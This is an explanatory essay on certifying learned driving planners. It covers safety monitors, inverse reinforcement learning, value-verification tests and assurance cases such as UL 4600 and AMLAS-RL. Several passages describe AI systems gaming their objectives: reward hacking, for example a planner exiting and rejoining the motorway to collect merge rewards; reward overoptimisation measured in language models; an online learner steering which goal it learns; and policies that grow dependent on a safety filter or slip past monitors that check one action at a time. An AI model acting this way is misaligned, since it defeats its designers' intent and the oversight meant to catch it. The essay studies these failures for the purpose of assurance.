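Detecting unfairness requires comparing how a planner treats different road users, but a run-time monitor checks one merge at a time. Suppose a planner learned from drivers who gave way to lorries and pushed in front of motorcycles. When it merges, it makes lorry drivers brake at 0.5 m/s² and motorcyclists at 2.5 m/s². The monitor would accept every merge because the braking is always within a limit of 3 m/s². An auditor could find the pattern in the logs, provided the cars recorded what was behind them.

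A filter can also permit behaviour that puts pressure on people. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to play a touchdown game against a person. The robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or initiated a collision, and its filter guarded against those failures. Within those limits, it learned to feint past its opponent. When it attacked, the person's peak speed averaged 2.14 m/s and their peak acceleration averaged 5.83 m/s². Against robots trained by four other methods, the averages were at most 1.86 m/s and 3.17 m/s².

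The filter placed no limit on how hard the person had to work, and it would have worked the same way for a robot with a friendlier goal. The experiment was small, though, with only ten trials per method in each role, and it used a game, in which making the opponent work hard is the point. On the road, drivers might learn that certain cars push in, and start slowing down whenever they see one. Hard braking would then become rarer because people had given way in advance. A monitor could count this as a harm only if it had information about how they would otherwise have driven.

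Sometimes no action is safe. Suppose a lorry drops its load 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop, so it hits the load at about 45 km/h. Swerving would avoid the load but put the car in front of a motorcyclist. The definition of a perfect filter covers only states from which the system can remain safe, so it does not specify what to do here. A real fallback would probably brake, and the engineers who wrote it would have chosen who bears the risk. They can make such situations rarer by requiring the car to keep more space around it, but the car would then make slower progress.

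### Training with the filter in place

Even when a monitor can prevent a harm, using it during training can change what the policy learns. If a filter always slows a spacecraft that approaches too fast, the policy may never learn to slow down by itself.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to investigate this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). The table gives success rates for docking a simulated spacecraft, using one of the training algorithms and one type of monitor. Each row averages ten training runs.

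| Task | Penalty for interventions during training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to depend on the monitor. The outcome varies with the random numbers used in training, and penalising an agent when the monitor intervenes makes dependence less likely. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, agents succeeded every time with or without the monitor.

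Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found a similar effect in a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, where the maximum score was 250. Policies trained with the filter and a light penalty for corrections averaged 214.1 with the filter on and 31.2 with it off. With a penalty ten times heavier, they averaged 210.7 with the filter on or off, although the scores varied much more with it off. Policies from every training method broke the safety limits with the filter off.

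This dependence would undermine the argument for certification credit. The ground-spoiler calculation assumed the network gives only one wrong command in 10,000 flight hours. Suppose the network was trained with the interlock in place and gives a wrong command every hour, because such commands had no consequences in training. The same interlock, which misses one wrong command in 100,000, would let one through every 100,000 hours, 10,000 times too often. An authority should ask how often the network gives unsafe commands in simulation with the monitor switched off.

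A policy trained without the filter can also perform poorly when the filter is added later. When Wu and colleagues added their filter to such policies, the share of simulated games without a safety violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but the policies still won far less often than those trained with the filter. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections disrupted their play. Training with the filter and penalising the policy whenever it intervenes is a reasonable compromise, as long as developers also test the policy without the filter.

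### What overrides reveal

An override gives some information about a planner's goal. Suppose a planner tries to pull out when the van would have to brake at 4 m/s² and waiting would take six seconds. If it minimises the two-part cost, 4*b* must be less than 6*a*, so *b* is below 1.5*a*. Repeated overrides of this kind would suggest that a network copying human drivers also gives other people's braking little weight. The size of the correction also helps, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treat it as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was.

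The frequency of overrides is harder to interpret. Frequent overrides are a good reason to investigate a planner's goal, but they do not identify it, because they can have other causes. A monitor that assumes snow will intervene often on a dry road, and so will one whose sensor underestimates distances. Wu and colleagues trained all their policies for the same game, but those trained without the filter needed frequent correction, so the difference came from how they were trained, not from the game.

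A low override rate is even weaker evidence. If developers penalise overrides to discourage the planner from relying on the monitor, an aggressive planner can learn to pull out when the van is 31 metres behind instead of 29. The overrides then stop, which removes a warning sign, but the planner still gives other drivers too little weight.

### Learning the monitor's limits from people

Developers who cannot write down a limit can try to learn one from demonstrations, using a method called inverse constraint learning. The method assumes that the reward is known and looks for a hidden rule that explains why experts did not choose behaviour with a higher reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) sets out an early version, and *How To Not Drive* (2021) adapts the idea to driving.

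*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that alternates between two steps. R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) is its expected cost under the current estimate of the constraint, and β is a fixed threshold.

1. Find the policy with the largest R(π) for which C(π) ≤ β, and add it to a list.
2. Change the constraint to make the lowest C(π) on the list as high as possible, while keeping C(experts) ≤ β.

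Suppose the reward counts only progress. The first policy drives five metres behind the car in front, but the experts never come closer than 20 metres. The second step therefore penalises short gaps, and the next policy keeps further back. The steps repeat until the policy drives like the experts.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tests four methods of inferring constraints from demonstrations on a simulated motorway built from recordings of real traffic. The true rule was to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. Nobody knows the exact limits that real drivers observe, so the researchers trained an artificial expert on the rule and used its driving as the demonstrations. Policies trained on the constraints that each method learned broke the true rule in 19%, 31%, 33% and 41% of runs. The method with the lowest violation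 rate also had the lowest average reward, at −17, while the others scored between 2 and 5.

Some of these violations may come from imperfect policy training, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports better results on the same task. Still, a safety monitor would need far lower error rates. This test was also easier than the real problem, because the rule was known and the demonstrations obeyed it. When Gaurav and colleagues applied three methods to real motorway driving, the methods learned different limits. Compared with the third, two of them gave high constraint costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in.

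Assuming a known reward is a serious obstacle for the merge planner. Gaurav and colleagues assume this because it is hard to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. A driver who waits for the van may have a firm rule against making others brake, or may not be in a hurry.

People's caution can partly solve this problem. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses a grid with a cliff along one side, where players can spend points to make their moves more reliable. At care level *c*, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c). Going from level 9 to level 10 reduces the chance of a slip by 1 in 1,024, so a player who spends one point on it must consider a slip at least 1,024 times as bad as losing a point. Ten runs by one of the researchers that included this signal were enough to show that a fall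 was severe, although the estimates varied considerably. Even 10,000 simulated runs without the signal produced a large underestimate of the penalty for falling. Drivers who slow down near a school may give a similar signal, but nobody labels their level of care.

A learned limit also depends on the vehicles in the recordings. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions the method recovers the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, a larger set than the failures themselves. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 25 metres before an obstacle, while a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres. A lorry whose monitor used the limit learned from cars could hit the obstacle at 14 m/s.

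Learning the limit moves the inference problem into the monitor, the part of the system engineers were supposed to be able to trust. It also threatens the monitor's independence from the planner, which certification credit requires. If developers estimate both the planner's weights and the monitor's limit from drivers in a city where everybody pushes in, the planner will push in and the monitor will probably allow it.

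## Can evidence show that an inferred objective is the right one?

A safety monitor does not determine the ratio of *b* to *a*, whether engineers wrote the monitor's limits by hand or learned them from people. The merge planner's developers still have to show that the ratio matches what people want. This is a validation problem because the ratio works like a requirement.

Standard testing methods offer little help in showing that an inferred objective is the right one. Ellis and colleagues sort assurance methods by the stage of a system's life, and they list learning from people's examples, interventions and rankings as a development method. Their test-and-evaluation stage includes standards, software tests, test generation and accuracy metrics, but no way to check a goal learned from people.

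### From choices to weights

To infer a reward from driving, engineers need a model of how a driver's goals lead to actions. The earlier formula for the share of drivers who pull out in front of the van assumes a *noisily rational* driver, who usually but not always takes the better option. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a more general version. The probability that this driver chooses manoeuvre *m* in situation *s* is equivalent to:

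P(m | s) = e^(Q(s, m)/λ) / Σ e^(Q(s, m′)/λ)

Q(s, m) = r(s, m) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

The sum runs over every available manoeuvre *m′*. The reward r is the driver's immediate gain, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The noise level λ sets how often the driver takes a worse option. The earlier formula is the special case with two options, no future rewards and λ equal to 1.

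Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a model from economics leads to the same formula. In that model, people always choose what is best for them, but they have passing reasons that an observer cannot see. If 27% of drivers pull out, they may have chosen partly at random or been late for work, and the recordings look the same either way. An authority might want a planner to account for good reasons but not for random lapses.

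Engineers can also ask people which of two merges they prefer. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, where R is the total reward of a merge:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of people prefer A, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Developers can choose the pairs, so they can ask about situations that are rare on the road. But people may be more patient when watching a video than when driving.

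With either kind of data, engineers look for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved global route quality by 16% to 24%, so the method can work at very large scale. For certification, accurate predictions of new choices would support a claim that the weights fit the recorded drivers, as long as the authority accepts that the car will meet similar situations.

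### What recordings of light traffic leave open

Suppose engineers score each option on progress, in seconds, and on the braking it imposes, in m/s². The reward is *a* times progress minus *b* times braking. In light traffic, every recorded driver yields, which scores 4 for progress and 0 for braking, when cutting in would score 5 and 2.

Yielding is at least as good as cutting in when 4*a* ≥ 5*a* − 2*b*, or when *b* is at least half of *a*. Every ratio of *b* to *a* from 0.5 upwards fits the recordings perfectly. In heavier traffic, yielding scores only 1 for progress, while cutting in still scores 5 and 2. The table compares two planners that fit the recordings, with *a* set to 1.

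| Traffic | Planner with *b* = 1 | Planner with *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Light (recorded) | Yield 4, cut in 3: yields | Yield 4, cut in −1: yields |
| Heavier (not recorded) | Yield 1, cut in 3: cuts in | Yield 1, cut in −1: yields |

A million more recordings of drivers yielding in light traffic would not help to choose between the planners.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Each observed choice rules out the rewards under which some other option would have been better, but a large set of rewards usually remains. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. They suggested picking the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. In light traffic, the margin for yielding is 2*b* − *a*. If both weights must lie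 between 0 and 1, the margin is widest when *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. The resulting planner gives no weight to progress and would never make anyone brake, even if it had to stop at the end of the slip road. The recordings provide no evidence for choosing this reward over the others that fit them.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a reward gives the car 10 points for joining a motorway and takes away 10 points for leaving one. If future points count as much as present ones, the two cancel on any journey that starts and ends off the motorway, so the planner behaves as if neither existed. This is an example of reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward F for moving from situation *s* to *s′*:

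new reward = F + γ × Υ(s′) − Υ(s)

The function Υ can assign any value to each situation without changing the best behaviour. An engineer who noticed only the 10 points for merging would wrongly conclude that the planner merges readily.

Other ambiguity does matter, because some rewards that fit the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour when traffic responds differently. In Cao and colleagues' model, *n* situations with *k* options each have *n* × *k* unknown rewards. Even perfect knowledge of the drivers' behaviour gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. With 1,000 situations and five options, 1,000 of the 5,000 numbers remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything that never occurs in it, so if no recorded driver met a closed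 lane, the reward for driving into one could be anything.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such ambiguities, so that engineers can check whether the ones a particular kind of data leaves matter for their purpose. For the merge planner, adding a constant to every reward would not matter, but changing the ratio would.

### Adding a second kind of traffic

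The developers can learn more by recording heavier traffic as well. Real drivers don't all choose alike, and with the noisily rational model the share who cut in is informative. Let L be the natural logarithm of the number who cut in divided by the number who yield. With λ equal to 1, the model gives:

light traffic: L₁ = a − 2b

heavier traffic: L₂ = 4a − 2b

If 27% cut in when traffic is light, L₁ is −1. Weights of 1 for both *a* and *b* fit this exactly, but so do 0.2 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, a ratio of 3. The second equation distinguishes between these pairs. If 88% cut in when traffic is heavier, L₂ is 2 and both weights are 1. If only 40% do, L₂ is −0.4 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.6.

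Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, either identifies the reward up to a constant or shows that no reward fits both. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses "sufficiently different" as a condition on a matrix that engineers can check. In the merge example, a second situation in which cutting in saved two seconds and imposed 4 m/s² would fail the check, because both sides of the trade-off would have doubled and the second equation would repeat the first.

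The developers can also test the model itself. With both weights equal to 1, it predicts that half of drivers will cut in when doing so saves two seconds and imposes 2 m/s². If only a fifth do, something in the model is wrong. A certifier could ask for predictions like this before the developers collect the data.

In practice, small differences between environments are not enough to estimate *a* precisely. With 1,000 recorded merges in each kind of traffic and both weights equal to 1, the standard error of *a* is about 0.04. If cutting in saved 1.1 seconds instead of four in the second kind of traffic, the standard error would be about 1, as large as *a*. Rare, severe outcomes are also hard to learn about. The method in the study by Hanslope and Aitchison would recover the true reward with unlimited data, but after 10,000 simulated runs it badly underestimated the penalty for falling off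 a cliff.

Researchers who can design the environments need fewer of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if researchers can try any rules for how actions change the situation, they can recover the reward as far as is theoretically possible with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Developers could approximate this by putting volunteers in a driving simulator, but the authority would have to accept that people merge there as they do on the road.

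Engineers often do not know how much drivers discount the future, so they have to assume a value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which every assumed pair of discount factors led to a reward that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

The other assumption concerns the van's driver, who reacts to the merging car. If van drivers always make room when they see an indicator, the recordings never show what a merging driver would do if the van held its speed. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when agents respond to each other, the exact reward can be impossible to recover from observations of one fixed pair of policies.

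Recordings from several kinds of traffic could still be good certification evidence that the weights describe the recorded drivers, but only if the authority accepts that those drivers had the same goals, and were equally consistent, in every kind of traffic. Drivers stuck in a queue may become impatient, for example, and if their *a* rises, the calculation above gives the wrong value for both weights.

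### Courtesy or misjudgement?

Suppose all those conditions hold, and the developers find a ratio of 3. The drivers may consider 1 m/s² of imposed braking as bad as losing three seconds. Or their ratio may be 1, and they may overestimate the braking they impose by a factor of three. They would then treat 2 m/s² as 6 m/s² and, in every kind of traffic, make the same choices as drivers who have a ratio of 3 and judge braking accurately. A planner with accurate sensors should use a ratio of 3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

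In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which here means whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A driver who always yields could be considerate and choose well, be inconsiderate and always do the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and yield out of habit. Unlike the ambiguity in light traffic, this ambiguity may remain even when engineers observe people in more environments.

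Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when many are possible, fails to identify a person's goals. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces an explanation that is almost as simple, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. A realistic explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include how strong each human bias is and when it occurs. They acknowledge that the argument depends on choosing a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

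One reply is that the proof allows for drivers who don't exist, such as motorists who are trying to fail, and that an authority gives up little by ruling them out. People also often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign of shared *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

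The reply works against the absurd cases but not against the threefold misjudgement, which is quite believable. Developers could measure that misjudgement separately by asking drivers to estimate how hard the van had to brake. They would still have to assume that drivers care about the actual braking and would drive differently if they knew their estimates were wrong. The result therefore shows an authority that developers must state an assumption about human error, and that driving data alone cannot support that assumption. It is not evidence for or against a particular planner.

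### Guarantees without the true weights

Developers may not need to show that an inferred objective is the right one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng treat an expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and braking. They cannot guarantee that their algorithms will recover the expert's true reward. But a planner that achieves the same average features as the expert also achieves the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

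For example, suppose the recorded drivers average 4.2 for progress and 0.6 for imposed braking, and the planner averages 4.1 and 0.7. If the weights *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1, the planner falls short of the drivers by 0.1*a* + 0.1*b*, which is 0.1 whatever the ratio of the weights.

This guarantee could be useful certification evidence, because an authority can check it without knowing *a* or *b*. The authority would have to accept that only progress and braking matter, that average results are enough, that the tests contain the same mix of traffic as the road, and that the recorded drivers are a good enough standard. The guarantee does not cover heavier traffic if nobody recorded any.

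A high-confidence performance bound directly accounts for uncertainty about the weights. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum published one such method in 2018. Engineers start with a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before they see any data, and update it using people's choices. For each reward that remains plausible, they then calculate the planner's loss, which is how much worse it would do than the best possible behaviour. The 95% bound is the loss that the planner stays within under rewards that together hold 95% of the updated probability.

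Suppose *a* is 1 and the engineers' prior for *b* is uniform between 0 and 3.5. The light-traffic recordings, in which everyone yields, rule out values below 0.5 and leave the remaining values equally likely. A planner that cuts in when traffic is heavier loses 2*b* − 4 points whenever the true *b* is above 2. Since *b* has a 95% chance of being below 3.35, the 95% bound on the loss is 2.7 points. If the prior had gone up to 10.5, the same recordings would have given a bound of 16 points.

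The bound is sound if the model and the prior are. But in situations the data don't cover, the prior largely determines the result. An authority could accept the bound as evidence only after agreeing to the prior or seeing that any reasonable prior gives an acceptable result.

A stricter kind of bound covers every environment. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that if two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every situation, a planner optimal for one loses at most ε under the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound guarantees a loss of at most one point only if the reward is accurate to within 0.005 points everywhere. Developers would have trouble showing this accuracy even for situations they had recorded, and an authority would have to take it on trust for all others.

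### A driving test for values

Brown and colleagues' main proposal is a short test, like a driving test, that a person can give to a machine. The examiner starts with a reward and works out which choices score higher under it than the alternatives. Each such choice becomes an inequality that the machine's weights must satisfy. The examiner removes any inequality that follows from the others and turns the rest into questions.

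Suppose an authority decides that *b* should be three times *a*. A planner with those weights yields in both light and heavier traffic. Another planner does the same if 2*b* > *a* in light traffic and 2*b* > 4*a* in heavier traffic. As long as *a* is positive, the second inequality implies the first, so the authority needs to check only whether the planner rates yielding as the better option in heavier traffic. A planner with both weights at zero would have fitted the recordings, but it fails this check because the inequalities are strict.

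Passing this test proves that the planner chooses as the authority would in those two situations, but not that their ratios match. A planner with a ratio of 2.2 would pass, but if the wait were five seconds, it would cut in while the authority's planner would still yield. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check a rational agent across all environments with the same situations and reward, to within a chosen loss. But the examiner must learn what the agent would do in every situation in both environments, so the test may require far more than two answers.

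The guarantees assume that the machine chooses rationally according to some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the examiner. An examiner who can only watch the machine's actions, and cannot assume it is rational, cannot verify it exactly with any finite number of observations. For example, a machine that cut in at random 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing 100 questions. A network that always gives the same answer to the same question avoids this problem, but no examiner can ask about every situation.

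Brown and colleagues tried the approach in a driving simulation where the examiner's reward was not written down. They inferred it from preferences between pairs of trajectories, then generated a test. When a computer with a hidden reward supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with preferences from real people produced a test that was 72% accurate, which is promising for an initial study but far too low for certification.

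This method is the most like certification of those discussed so far, because the authority sets the questions and does not need to trust the developers' estimate. Engineers can verify the rationality assumption by checking the code if the planner adds up two weighted scores and picks the option with the best total, but not if it is a network that copies drivers. In either case, the authority needs its own weights, or at least its own answers to the test. It could get these from a panel, as pilots and other stakeholders helped to settle the costs in ACAS X, but would then have to defend the panel's judgement.

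### When more search makes a planner worse

A learned reward that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner that searches hard for the highest score. Suppose an ordinary merge has a true value of 1, which the learned reward estimates correctly because the recordings contain many like it. The planner can also consider unusual merges with a true value of −2, which the learned reward estimates with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An unusual merge scores higher than the ordinary one only if its error is above +3, which has a probability of about 0.13%.

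If the planner considers ten unusual merges, it picks one of them about 1% of the time, and the average true value of its choices is 0.96. If it considers 1,000, at least one probably has an error large enough for the planner to choose it. The planner picks an unusual merge 74% of the time, and the average true value falls to −1.2. The reward is the same in both cases, but the more thorough search is more likely to find the reward's worst errors.

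Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in language models in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against one of the trained reward models, the score from that reward model kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. Using a larger trained reward model, or training it on more data, delayed the decline.

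Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed mathematically in 2025 that, for a given distribution of data, a sufficiently small average error in the learned reward guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed average error, some realistic distributions of data still allow very poor behaviour, because optimisation leads the system into situations that were rare in the data, where large errors hardly affect the average. An authority therefore shouldn't accept a low test error for the reward as sufficient evidence unless the developers can also show that the planner keeps to situations the data cover well.

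The problem can be worse if the system keeps learning its reward while acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. If the child expects to score 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor, the best strategy is to ask the mother, which means choosing the goal instead of learning it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that such an agent may even take actions that are certain to lower its score under every reward it is considering.

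For a planner with fixed weights, developers can reduce the risk by limiting the search to merges that resemble the recorded ones. They can also show people the merges the planner chooses, including the unusual ones, and ask whether they are acceptable. This review would be better evidence than the reward's accuracy on human driving, because it concentrates on the errors the search has found. The authority would have to accept that the reviewed merges represent the ones the planner will choose in service, and that the reviewers can recognise a bad one.

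## Could an assurance case cover an inferred objective?

The merge planner's developers can collect evidence such as a proof about the monitor, road test results, weights fitted to recordings of drivers, and people's verdicts on the merges the planner chooses. An authority still has to decide what conclusion this evidence supports. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a conclusion about the system, so that an assessor can examine each step. Engineers call it a safety case when the conclusion is about safety, and the new UN rules for automated driving require one.

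### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report. They also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

For the merge planner, a smaller claim might be that fewer than one merge in 10,000 makes another driver brake harder than 3 m/s². The evidence could be 100,000 simulated merges in which this never happened. By the 3/n rule, that is more than enough if simulated drivers behave like real ones. The argument includes that assumption, and an assessor may not accept it.

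Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as logs in which one merge in 1,000 made a van brake at 4 m/s². An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing it is false, such as the possibility that simulated van drivers react faster than real ones. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

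Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Bragg and Habli (2018) use it in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* to sketch a case for a system that learns by trial and error. Rectangles hold the claims, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Developers whose system has an inferred objective could use the diamond to acknowledge that they have no evidence for that objective.

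### UL 4600 leaves the meaning of "safe" to the developer

UL 4600 is an American standard covering safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, from March 2023, added driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

UL 4600 consists of claims that a manufacturer must support and long lists of points to consider, called prompt elements. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering. The standard leaves the manufacturer some freedom over the evidence, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that to support the claim that a car perceives its surroundings well enough, the manufacturer must report at least how often the car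 misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk as defined by the safety case. Whoever writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means. The merge planner's developers could define it in terms of injuries, without mentioning the ratio of *b* to *a*. If they included inconsiderate merging, they would have to support a claim about it. UL 4600 thus allows a safety case to cover an inferred objective, but its definition of safety does not require it.

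### AMLAS and its assumption about requirements

The University of York developed AMLAS, a more detailed method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At each stage, developers fill in a reusable argument with their own evidence. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists AMLAS among the guidance applicants can consider for certified aircraft.

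AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The table compares the two.

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Assign some of the system's safety requirements to the component | Same |
| Safety requirements | Translate them into terms that engineers can implement and test | Often keep them as requirements on behaviour over a whole journey |
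| Data management | Set data requirements and produce datasets | Write plans for training, internal testing and verification |
| Model learning | Train and test the model | Also design the reward and record it in a log |
| Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Also look for high reward from unwanted behaviour |
| Deployment | Test the model within the system and log its errors | Log sequences of actions, since one bad choice may follow from earlier ones |

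Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the translation step with a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. They turn this into a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Developers could translate "never make a van brake harder than 3 m/s²" in a similar way, but to translate "do not inconvenience other drivers unreasonably" they would first have to decide what counts as unreasonable.

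AMLAS does not help with that decision. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements assigned to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. This is sensible for a pedestrian detector, because other engineers can work out how early the car must detect someone. For the merge planner, it passes the question of the right ratio to the engineers writing the vehicle's safety case, who have no better answer.

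### Reward hacking and the wheeled vehicle

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the designers intended. If developers rewarded the planner for each completed merge, it could earn more reward by leaving the motorway at every exit and rejoining.

In AMLAS-RL, developers start to guard against this before they write a reward, by identifying safety requirements that conflict with the main goal. These requirements will need a penalty or a separate limit on the total cost of violations. Developers design the reward at the model learning stage, but use it only to see whether the system is learning. Evidence of safety must come from tests against the requirements. A separate team writes some of these tests and keeps its plan from the developers so that they cannot tune the system to pass. If the system earns its reward in an unwanted way, the developers may have to return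 to the requirements and add what they left out.

This protects against trusting the reward too much, but testers can recognise a hack only if it breaks a requirement or looks wrong. AMLAS-RL also inherits the assumption that the requirements are correct. A planner trained on a ratio estimated from pushy drivers would earn its reward as intended, so testers would find no hack.

The York researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost reward for hitting an obstacle or entering any of several unsafe zones.

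| Test | Reached the goal in time | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 60% | At most 20 per journey | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random journeys | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random journeys | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 journeys starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The researchers advised returning to the data management stage, so the vehicle never reached deployment. The lower success rate could be chance, since 250 journeys give a standard error of about three percentage points, but the 50% increase in time spent in unsafe zones is harder to attribute to chance.

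The example supports using a separate team with its own difficult tests. It does not show that AMLAS-RL can detect reward hacking, because the researchers discuss only a hypothetical case, in which the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse and damages its cargo.

### Overarching Properties

Aviation researchers have proposed a more general basis for approval, called the Overarching Properties. These came out of workshops that the FAA sponsored to reduce its many assurance objectives to a small set. Daw and Holloway list the three properties in *From Skepticism to Understanding*.

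| Property | What the applicant must show | For the merge planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The written requirements, including any ratio, capture how people want it to merge |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | The planner meets those requirements in the traffic it will encounter |
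| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | Anything else it has learned does not compromise safety |

Intent is close to validation, and Correctness is close to verification. The working group avoided the words "validation" and "verification" because people tend to rely on their own understanding of familiar terms and ignore the definitions they are given.

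The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these needs and constraints, and applicants cannot demonstrate the properties without it. Applicants must also assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and the framework allows them to state this assumption without justifying it.

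An inferred objective puts that assumption in doubt. The merge planner's developers might propose their recordings of drivers as the record of desired behaviour. Daw and Holloway mention a drone project that used a physical model instead of conventional requirements, so the record need not be ordinary text. But the recordings show what drivers did, including what they did badly. A written ratio of 3 would be a better record, because stakeholders could examine its consequences and object. The developers would then have to show that 3 is what the stakeholders want.

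Researchers have already applied the properties to learned components, including a neural network that monitored the health of an aircraft's backup battery. They established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative enough. A component can therefore fall short on Intent even when it has a measurable right answer.

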